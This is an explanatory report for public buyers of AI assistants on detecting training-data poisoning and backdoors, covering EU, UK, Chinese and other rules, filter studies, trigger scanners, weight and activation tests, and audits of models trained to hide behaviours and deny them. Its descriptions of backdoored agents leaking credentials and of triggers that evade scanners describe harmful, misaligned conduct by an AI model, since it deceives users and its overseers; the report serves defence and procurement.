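Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including under an open-source licence, must publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which covers all stages of training, from pretraining to final tuning. The table shows how the developer in the example might complete it.

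| Section | What the developer must provide | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Provider | Name and contact details, and a representative if it is based outside the EU | The developer's Dublin office |
| 1.2 Model | Versions covered, any model it was adapted from, date of release in the EU | Version 2.5, released in March 2026 |
| 1.3 Overall data | Size within a broad range, types of content, latest collection date, languages | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of English web text |
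| 2.1 Public datasets | Names of large datasets, with links, and a general description of the rest | Common Crawl |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed any; names of other private datasets only if publicly known | None |
| 2.3 Crawled data | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour, dates, types of site, main domains | None |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it used conversations or data from its other services | No |
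| 2.5 Synthetic data | Names of models that generated training data, with links to their summaries | None |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, for example of data from hired writers | Sample conversations for tuning |
| 3.1 Copyright | How it respected requests not to use content for text and data mining | Followed websites' crawler instructions |
| 3.2 Illegal content | General measures to avoid or remove it | Keyword lists and classifiers |
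| 3.3 Other processing | Anything else, voluntarily | Left blank |

The form has no field for poisoning, hashes or individual documents. A developer could describe its defences against poisoning in section 3.3 but does not have to. The Commission says the form is mainly meant to help people enforce copyright, data protection and other rights. It is also meant to help researchers evaluate the data's risks, but not specifically to help buyers check the data's security.

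The size range shows how little precision the form requires. The example corpus holds about a trillion tokens, but the developer would tick the same box for two billion or nine trillion.

Developers must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it supplies more than 3% of the data of that type from all the public datasets used. If the developer in the example drew its trillion tokens from several public datasets, it would not have to name any that supplied up to 30 billion tokens. At the example's average document length, that is 30 million documents, or 120,000 times as many as the 250 in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiment.

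### How developers must list web domains

For pages that a developer or its contractor crawled, the template requires a list of the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

If the developer had crawled its billion documents itself from ten million domains, it would have to list the top tenth, or one million domains, while a small firm would list 1,000. The longer list could be very useful to the agency. A network like Pravda, which published millions of articles on fewer than 200 websites, might well have sites in the top tenth, and a program could compare the list with the network's known domains in seconds.

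The list would be much less useful against a smaller attack. Someone who spread 250 poisoned documents over 50 new websites would have five on each, probably too few for any of the sites to appear on the list. The list would also give no reason to suspect a newspaper whose site carried poisoned comments.

The rule itself also has a large gap. The template treats Common Crawl snapshots as public datasets, which belong in section 2.1, but the domain list covers only section 2.3. The developer in the example took its documents from Common Crawl, so it can name Common Crawl without listing any domains. If its own crawler had collected the same pages, it would have had to list a million domains.

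The European Commission recommends that, on request, developers tell people with a legitimate interest, including copyright holders, whether they used content from a domain missing from the list. The agency would ask a similar question about a propaganda network. But the recommendation is voluntary and concerns protected works, so an agency should include a right to this information in its contract.

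The summary also contains little information about what the supplier has done to the model. A firm that modifies a model becomes its provider, and must publish its own summary, only if the change is substantial. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing power used for the original training. Tuning the model on 20,000 letters would use far less than that, so no public summary would mention the letters.

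### What published summaries tell a buyer

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Swiss team behind the Apertus models all used the Commission's form, with very different results. The table draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus 1.5.

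| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Named public text datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | Six large datasets with links, and a link to a full list |
| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | "Yes", without a name |
| Crawl period | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Not given |
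| Crawled domains | Types of site, such as research repositories | Types of site, and endings such as .com and .org | Not given |
| Synthetic data | Names three OpenAI models and mentions unnamed others | Types of model, without names | "Yes", without details |
| Removing illegal content | Possible methods, including keyword rules and classifiers | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking | A toxicity classifier, with a link to its training data |

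An agency could not tell from the OpenAI or Anthropic summary whether the Pravda sites were in the training data, because neither company lists domains or states which Common Crawl snapshots it used. The steps they describe against illegal content would also miss most poisoned text.

OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so it cannot have crawled anything in March 2013. Another organisation may have collected the earliest pages, or the date may refer to when their authors published them. A buyer could ask OpenAI which explanation is correct, because the difference is important for tracing a poisoned page.

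OpenAI also states that its disclosures on the types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". A buyer should be wary of a statement that covers training that has not happened yet. The Commission lets one summary cover several versions if it would be identical for each. If further training makes the summary outdated, the developer must update it every six months, or sooner after a significant change. This is a better rule than tying renewal to version numbers, but a model trained on newly crawled pages could still be in use for months before the summary changed.

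The Apertus summary is the most useful of the three, although it leaves most of the crawling section blank. An investigator can download the linked datasets and search them for a suspicious website. The team filtered the datasets again before training, so a match would show that a page was available to the team, but someone would still have to check whether it had passed the extra filters. As of July, the team had published its preparation code for the first version's text but not yet for version 1.5.

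### How complete the summaries are

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026 for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored these documents on up to 242 points, such as whether a field was complete and whether readers could act on the answer. Microsoft's document scored lowest. Microsoft answered a question about training data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information.

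More developers published summaries as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the researchers work, counted 39 by early August. Its most recent tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. The lab calls the count of 46 preliminary, and some of those models may share a summary with a related model.

The lab gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Apertus 1.5 a B+ and an A+. These grades mainly reflect how well a summary would help people exercise their rights. A developer could get an A by naming every dataset without having searched any of them, so a security buyer should not treat an A as a sign of clean data.

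The domain list has been the clearest failure. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider had named the websites it crawled, and most of those using Common Crawl did not give the version. Each version is a public snapshot that anyone can search for a page, so disclosing it would help an investigator a good deal. Disclosure would also reveal very little about how a developer selects its data, which weakens the trade secrets argument for leaving the version out.

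In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Will Orr (2026) argues that laws requiring developers to disclose their training datasets will not make them accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems remain hidden. The risk of data poisoning partly supports his argument, because a list of datasets doesn't show how well the developer filtered them. But when a website is newly exposed as a source of poisoned data, an agency first needs the list to check whether its system was trained on that site.

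### Enforcement so far

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. A developer that breaks them risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. If they have lost some of the information, or would find it disproportionately hard to retrieve, they must state and justify the gap.

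The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These included developers that had not published a summary. The Commission also asked some makers of the most advanced models about security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said those questions were mainly about how the companies stop people or AI from stealing a model.

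Even strict enforcement would leave the agency's main question unanswered, because the AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly but, under the Act, does not check whether particular content was in the training data. Mätzler mentions that the Office now has a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. The supplier in the example could use it if the developer refused to provide the Annex XII documentation.

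### The EU's model contract clauses

European agencies that want more than the Act gives them can start from model clauses for buying AI. A network of public buyers supported by the Commission published an updated set in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses are voluntary and bind a supplier only when an agency puts them in a contract. They leave matters such as price and liability to the rest of the contract.

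The full version turns the Act's high-risk requirements into contract terms, so an agency could hold a supplier to them before December 2027. The data clauses follow Article 10 and cover matters such as where the data came from, how the supplier prepared it and whether it is biased. The supplier must also provide technical documentation and cooperate with audits by the agency or someone acting for it.

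The clauses distinguish between datasets that belong to the public body, the supplier and third parties. In the example, the agency's old letters are in the first group, the supplier's 20,000 tuning examples in the second, and the developer's billion documents in the third. An audit of the supplier could cover the first two fairly easily. The auditor could not inspect the developer's offices unless the supplier had secured that right in its own contract, and here the cloud company's contract would have to allow it too.

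An agency that uses these clauses should therefore specify in the annexes what it expects for the base model. It could require the Annex XII file, the Common Crawl snapshots used and an answer within a set time to any question about a named domain. If the supplier cannot get one of these, the agency should record that in the annex before anyone signs.

### The British code and the ETSI standard

The United Kingdom has no general AI law like the EU's. In January 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, a voluntary document with 13 principles. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, which matters to anyone writing it into a contract.

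Principle 8 covers training data from public sources. It warns that such data may be poisoned and that developers will probably discover this only after training, if at all. Developers *shall* therefore document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it in the model. The record *should* include at least the source, such as the address of the scraped page, and the date and time of collection. According to the code, this would let a developer check whether a reported poisoning attack had affected its own data.

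This is very close to the record of individual documents described earlier. The collection dates would help if an attacker had controlled a website for only a few months or had edited a Wikipedia page just before a snapshot.

The code would help less with a copy of the poisoned text on another site, because it does not require a hash of each document. It does require developers to release hashes of the model components they make available to others, which helps customers detect substituted weights.

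Most of the benefit goes to the developer, which keeps the record. The code recommends that developers include the sources of training data in their documentation and make it available to the firms that operate systems built on the model. It does not require them to give every buyer a list of addresses. Even if the developer in the example followed the code, the agency would still need a contract term requiring someone to search the record and report the result.

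Another principle puts some pressure on suppliers by requiring an operator that uses a poorly documented model to be able to justify the choice in writing, for instance because no alternative existed, and to share the justification with its users. The agency could ask its supplier for that justification before buying, since an honest answer would at least show that the supplier had noticed the missing records.

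ETSI, a European standards body, developed the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and then into a full European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard keeps the code's 13 principles and its approach to public training data. It is also voluntary, but buyers anywhere can cite it by number, and firms are used to contracts that require them to meet a standard.

A contract that required only compliance with the standard would not oblige the supplier to provide the page addresses and dates, because the standard only recommends them. The agency should state in the contract that it requires them.

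Britain's purchasing guidance is much less specific. Procurement Policy Note 017, from February 2025, suggests questions that departments can ask bidders about their use of AI, including its use in writing bids. The training data risk it addresses is that bidders might train AI on confidential government information. Like the main terms of the GSA clause, this protects information the government supplies but does little to show what a model was already trained on.

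British departments must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The form includes a field for describing the data used to develop the model. A department that bought a commercial assistant could fill in this field only with what the developer had disclosed, so the entry for a base model might be no more detailed than the EU summary.

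### Australia, Canada and China

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses on AI that agencies can add to their contracts. The clauses mainly cover a seller's use of AI and the protection of government data, so an agency worried about poisoned web pages in training data would probably need to add its own terms.

Canada instead secures access to the product. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions about people. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it, and to let outsiders audit it. This could help experts look for strange behaviour in the finished model, but it would not necessarily give them the training data, and testing the model would probably miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

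China is unusual in setting numerical tests for the training data itself. A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, sets security requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. Providers must assess each source before collecting from it and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. People then check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the whole training set, and at least 96% must pass. Providers must also keep records of where they got the data.

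These tests are meant to find content that the Chinese authorities prohibit, and they would do little against a small poisoning attack. A random sample of 4,000 documents from the example's one billion would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of 250 poisoned ones. Even if the reviewers found one, the corpus would pass, because the rule allows 160 failures. The record of sources would be more useful, for the same reasons as in Britain.

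### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Binding? | What it requires or recommends on training data | Poisoning mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, but only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Data governance, and a technical file on provenance and preparation | Yes, in Article 15 |
| AI Act, files on general-purpose models | Yes, with an exemption for many open-source models | Provenance and curation, for authorities and firms that build on the model | No |
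| AI Act, public summary | Yes; models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Large public datasets and the main domains crawled | No |
| EU model clauses | Only if an agency puts them in a contract | Data governance, documentation and audit | Security terms in the full version follow the Act |
| UK code of practice | No | Sources of public data, ideally with each page's address and collection time | Yes, as the reason for keeping records |
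| ETSI EN 304 223 | Only if a contract requires it | Largely the same as the UK code | Yes |
| UK Procurement Policy Note 017 | No, as regards the questions to bidders | Keeping confidential government information out of training | No |
| UK transparency records | Yes, for departments | A public description of the development data | Not a main subject |
| Australian model clauses | Only if an agency puts them in a contract | Mainly the protection of government data | Not a main subject |
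| Canadian directive | Yes, for federal departments | Checks on data quality and bias, and a right to test proprietary software | Not a main subject |
| China's TC260-003 | In practice, for public services that need official approval | Records of sources and sampling for prohibited content | Not the purpose of the sampling |

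## Checks that do not rely on the supplier's word

Most instruments that governments use give the agency a document written by the developer or supplier. An agency, or an assessor working for it, can also examine public training data, test the finished model, and set up the assistant so that a poisoned model could do less harm.

### Models with published training data

Fully open models are the only ones whose training data an outsider can examine without asking the developer. Two of the best known are Switzerland's Apertus and the Allen Institute's Olmo. The latest major version of Olmo listed in *Project Greenhouse* (2026) is Olmo 3, released in November 2025. Public money can pay for such models. For example, *Apertus* (2025), the Swiss model's technical report, acknowledges a grant from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

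When training data is published, outsiders can describe it in detail. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for telling whether a model was trained on a given text, breaks down the pretraining data of OLMo 2 into seven kinds of text from three source collections. It also reports that the 7-billion-parameter model went through the mixture once and the 32-billion-parameter model about one and a half times. An assessor who found a poisoned page could use such figures to estimate how many times the model was trained on it.

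An agency should check what "open" covers. *Project Greenhouse* does not count the research agent DR Tulu as fully open. The agent's developers released their training pipeline, but they started from an open-weight model whose pretraining data is not fully available.

Search tools make a published corpus much more useful. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one that traces a model's answers back to trillions of training tokens. It looks for long passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them. If an assistant built on Olmo gave a wrong pension age, staff could look for the page it came from without building an index themselves. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used a public index of Dolma, a corpus behind earlier OLMo models, because the corpus is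 so large.

Word-for-word matching can fail when text has been altered. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival tool. Matching would probably also struggle if a model paraphrased a planted claim. A backdoor is even harder to trace, because there is no suspicious answer to search for until somebody uses the trigger.

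The strongest models in late 2026 are closed, and fully open models perform less well, especially on long and difficult tasks. The gap is much smaller among small models. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), a fully open model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token matches or beats both fully open and open-weight models of similar active size. *Project Greenhouse* mentions an open project that in October 2026 was training a much larger model, with 535 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens.

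People give AI harder tasks than drafting replies about pension rules. The agency could test a fully open model and a closed one on a few hundred old letters to see whether the difference in their replies matters.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose the developer in the example let an assessor read a random sample of its billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. The chance that any one document is poisoned is p = 250 / 1,000,000,000. The chance that a sample of n documents contains at least one poisoned document is

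1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−np)

For a sample of one million, np is 0.25, which gives the one-in-five chance (22%) mentioned earlier. A 95% chance requires an np of about 3, or 12 million documents. At one minute each, reading them would take 200,000 hours, or roughly 100 working years. This estimate also assumes that readers recognise poison on sight, which is optimistic when the poison is a fluent paragraph with one odd phrase.

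| Poisoned documents in one billion | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12 million | 100 working years |
| 2,500 | 1.2 million | 10 working years |
| 1 million (0.1%) | 3,000 | 50 hours |

Sampling the corpus is a good way to discover that a propaganda network supplied a thousandth of it, but is useless for finding a small backdoor.

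An assessor can improve the odds of finding poisoned documents by sampling where they are more likely to be, such as web pages with comments. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of web pages. If the same share held in the training set and all 250 poisoned documents were among those pages, a sample of about 400,000 of them would be enough, but reading it would still take a little over three working years. The assessor would also have to guess the attacker's method correctly.

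An assessor who finds one poisoned document may be able to find the others. An attacker has to repeat a trigger for a model to learn it, so an assessor who notices a strange phrase in one document can search the whole corpus for it. With an index, the search takes seconds.

Tuning data is different because people can read it. One person could read the supplier's 20,000 letters in about two months, and an agency worried about backdoors should probably ask for such a reading before anything more sophisticated.

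### What automated filters catch

A filter can check every document, so it doesn't depend on a sample happening to include the poisoned ones. But it has to be able to detect poisoned documents, and the filters developers use on web data mostly aren't designed to.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several public filtering pipelines on material from Poison Fountain, a real poisoning service run by opponents of AI. Website owners forward requests from AI crawlers to the service, which returns newly generated text or code that reads normally but contains deliberate errors. The team collected 2,000 responses in August 2026. Three researchers checked 322 by hand and found invented facts, broken logic or similar defects in 68% of those.

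A pipeline built for the StarCoder2 code model kept 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The results for text varied widely between three pipelines, each named after the dataset it produced.

| Material | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

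FineWeb's figure of 13% might look like a fair defence until one sees that the same pipeline threw out nearly all the genuine documentation. Much of the poisoned text is written in the style of software manuals, and most of the rejections came from a single rule that most words must contain a letter. The pipeline was reacting to the format. (The comparison with unfiltered web pages is less telling, since only 28% of those were in English.)

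The researchers also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters, each alongside a clean version of the same data. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

The team tested whether language models could do the checking instead of people, giving six models the same instructions as the human annotators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans scored 0.92 among themselves. Better models may do better, but running one over a billion documents would still be expensive.

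These results show what gets past the filters, but they do not measure the harm it could do, because the team did not train a model on the material. They also assume that somebody uploads the poisoned code to the public repositories that code datasets are drawn from. Some of the text and code is reaching crawlers, and Common Crawl stored 14 Poison Fountain documents in the first half of 2026. All 14 were different, so a blocklist of hashes would not have stopped them.

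Filters designed to find poisoned data also raise false alarms. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that removed 5% to 10% of the examples in clean data from a single source and 20% in a clean mixture of sources. At those rates, the developer in the example would lose 50 million to 200 million good documents.

A developer might accept a filter that flags 50 million documents in a clean corpus, because it already discards most of what it crawls and loses little by deleting a harmless page. But the filter's flags give an assessor no usable evidence that a corpus is poisoned.

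Graf and colleagues suggest changes that don't require a filter to judge whether text is true. The extraction program could separate visitors' comments from the publisher's own text and drop them or filter them more strictly. The developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. It could also compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. An agency can ask whether a developer does any of this, and the answer would be more informative than a general statement that it filters its data.

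### Does an open corpus help attackers?

A developer that publishes its corpus and filters also shows attackers where to plant material and lets them test it in advance. Graf and colleagues raise this objection themselves, but add that nobody has yet worked out how much the information helps attackers. They also worry about languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily supply a large share of a model's training data. That concern applies to projects that aim to serve many languages, such as Apertus.

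Outsiders can also find material in a training dataset and report it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public dataset, for pages from a website that traps crawlers in an endless series of generated nonsense pages. They found one. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second, so they could identify the exact download that had brought it in.

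The reply seems stronger than the objection, mainly because secrecy hides less from attackers than one might think. Common Crawl is public, and developers of closed models use it too. Their filters probably resemble the published ones closely enough that an attacker could practise on those. But the researchers found that page because they already knew which site to look for.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

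An assessor who cannot see the training data can still test the model. In 2024, *Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training may leave a backdoor in place, and researchers have since put more effort into finding the triggers that activate backdoors.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It works in four steps:

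1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often recite the examples that taught them the backdoor, trigger included.
2. It picks out strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It places each string before ordinary questions and measures whether the model processes the string in isolation from the question, whether its answers become more predictable, and how far they depart from its normal ones.
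4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and flags the model if any of them sharply changes its behaviour.

The team tested Microsoft's scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six whose trigger made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. Two rival methods did worse on the same models. One of them, ICLScan, found only a third of the backdoors in a group of 12 models, while Microsoft's scanner found all of them.

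These results are good enough to be useful. If one model in a hundred contained a backdoor of this kind, a clean scan would lower the chance that the scanned model has one to roughly one in 800.

However, the researchers planted these backdoors through tuning, with fixed phrases as triggers. A model that saw 250 poisoned web pages among a billion others during pretraining may not recite them so readily. There is already some reason for doubt, because Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs that their own backdoored model had memorised its poisoned examples. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it cannot test a model available only through a remote interface. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one component of a wider defence.

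*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumes the assessor has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. Instead, they kept producing jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

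A much cruder method found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. The researchers tried about 24,000 single tokens on some 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they set off the bad behaviour. But they had put the planted trigger into the list of candidates, which a real assessor can't do. An assessor could try the whole vocabulary to find a trigger made of one common token. Testing two tokens in a row, even from this list, would mean 576 million pairs and more than 86 billion runs of the model.

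Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. For example, a backdoor might respond to any message that implies a certain year, however it is worded. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals, already knowing the behaviour they caused. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. For example, the instruction "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes a model's behaviour, which makes it a harmless trigger. A model has an almost unlimited number of these, so a search for unusual responses will mostly find harmless ones. Microsoft's scanner shows that the argument does not always hold for backdoors triggered by odd fixed phrases. The argument is more convincing for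 backdoors triggered by ordinary language, which a careful attacker would presumably choose.

### Looking inside the model

Some researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues start with a suspect model and a public one they assume to be clean. They tune the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's, then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for those on which the two still differ. Because the tuning copies the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, prompts close to the trigger should stand out.

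In a test on eight backdoored models, the method ranked a fixed set of 518 groups of prompts. The top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on a measure where 1 means that the most relevant groups all came first, while a random order scored about 0.02 or less. An assessor reading down the list would therefore have a decent chance of noticing what the backdoor was about.

The method only produces a ranking, so a person still has to decide whether the top of the list looks suspicious. It also needs test prompts near the trigger. The researchers asked for a few groups of these prompts when they generated the test set, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

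An assessor can also compare a model's weights before and after tuning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that at first flagged two of six clean models because they had been tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers rescaled the weight changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the run. The models were small, and the threshold for one family was based on a single clean model. In the example, this method might reveal a backdoor in the supplier's tuning data. It would not help detect one from poisoned web pages, because the base model would already have it before tuning.

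Inspecting a model for a backdoor is much easier once the inspector knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Researchers found internal features that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But the features that responded to a trigger did not always control the model's response, so disabling one might leave the backdoor working.

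### Questioning the model

The agency in the example has no weights to scan, but it can question its assistant. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works when an AI agent asks the questions. They trained each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. The agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

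With ordinary conversation alone, one of the agent's guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Tools that looked at the model's internals did less well, and some made the agent perform worse. Audits succeeded less often on models trained with example conversations than on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it.

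Those figures probably overstate how well an audit would find a backdoor, because many of the behaviours turned up in everyday answers, where a backdoor would not appear. Every model tested had something to find, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a simpler method, feeding a model's answer back to it as the next prompt to see whether it produces its own backdoor trigger. Across six backdoored models, this happened in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the tester repeated the same prompt. Clean models gave a false alarm in 2 of 1,185 rounds. If every round were independent and every model average, 100 rounds would find a trigger 89% of the time and wrongly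 flag a clean model 16% of the time. But results varied widely between models, and the loop found a trigger in 7% of rounds with one and never with another.

Narrow behaviours are harder to find by questioning the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), questioning mostly failed, but monitoring the tuning data revealed poisoned examples.

The table shows who could run each test on the assistant in the example.

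| Test | Access needed | Who could run it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files | The developer or the cloud company | None on 13 clean models |
| Matching activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Model files and a clean reference model | The developer or the cloud company | Gives a ranking, so a person has to judge |
| Comparing weights (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*) | Weights before and after tuning, plus clean models for comparison | Whoever holds both sets of weights | Two of six clean models at first, none after rescaling |
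| Audit by an AI agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Conversation; the best tool also needs plain-text continuation | The agency, at least in part | Unknown, since every model had a hidden behaviour |
| Feeding answers back (*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops*) | Conversation | The agency | 2 in 1,185 rounds |

The agency can run only the weaker tests itself, but it could ask for the others in its contract. Naming an independent assessor in the contract, with access to the cloud company's copy of the model, would be more useful than another signed statement. The developer could limit that access to a supervised machine, since the assessor only needs to run the model.

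### Limiting the damage

An agency that cannot rule out a backdoor can still limit the harm one could do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reviewed public incidents and found no confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a released model. Precautions are still worthwhile, particularly because the most useful ones also protect against ordinary mistakes and hackers.

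The cloud company should check the hash of the weights against one the developer published somewhere other than the download site. It should then scan the model files for malware, because Microsoft points out that attackers can also hide conventional malware in them that runs as soon as somebody loads the files. The agency can ask whether the company did both checks and whether it repeats them when the developer issues an update.

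The agency has more control over what the assistant reads while it is working. If the search function draws on pages that the public can edit, the supplier can hold back new edits for a day or more, as Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia snapshots. This helps only where moderators review the edits. A delay would not help against a fake pension website that nobody moderates, so the supplier would do better to limit the search to official sites.

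Permissions matter most. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that a model cannot delete files that the software around it cannot reach. It recommends mostly standard computer security measures: read-only access, passwords that give access only to what a task requires, human approval for serious actions, and backups that the system cannot alter. Written instructions to the model are a poor substitute. In an experiment with messages that spread from one AI agent to another, the most specific instruction reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%, while running the agents in a restricted environment stopped the spread.

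The assistant in the example needs to read incoming letters and pension guidance and write drafts. It does not need to send anything, change a case file or run commands. Without those permissions, it could not run a malicious command, even if it had a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted to make an agent do so. A wrong statement about pension rules could still get through if the clerk who approves the draft doesn't notice it.

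Monitoring a model in service may catch a backdoor when it fires. Many services speed up a large model by having a small "draft" model propose the next words, which the large model accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats a sudden rejection of most proposals as a possible sign of a backdoor. In its main experiments, it missed at most 0.3% of prompts with a trigger, largely because those backdoors fired almost every time. A backdoor that fired only occasionally would be easier to miss, and short, innocent answers caused false alarms.

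The more worrying failure occurs when the draft model has learned the same backdoor, because the two models then agree. A developer could easily cause this by training both on the same billion documents. An agency that pays for this monitoring should ask where the draft model came from.

If an assistant takes actions, those actions can be monitored without access to the weights or the training data. *SilentCall* (2026) shows that checking only the visible answers can miss a backdoor. Its backdoored agent gave users the same reply with or without the trigger, but with the trigger it also sent their credentials to an attacker.

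Finally, the agency should keep the assistant's prompts and drafts for as long as its privacy rules allow. If researchers publish a trigger two years from now, staff could search the records for it and find out which letters it affected.
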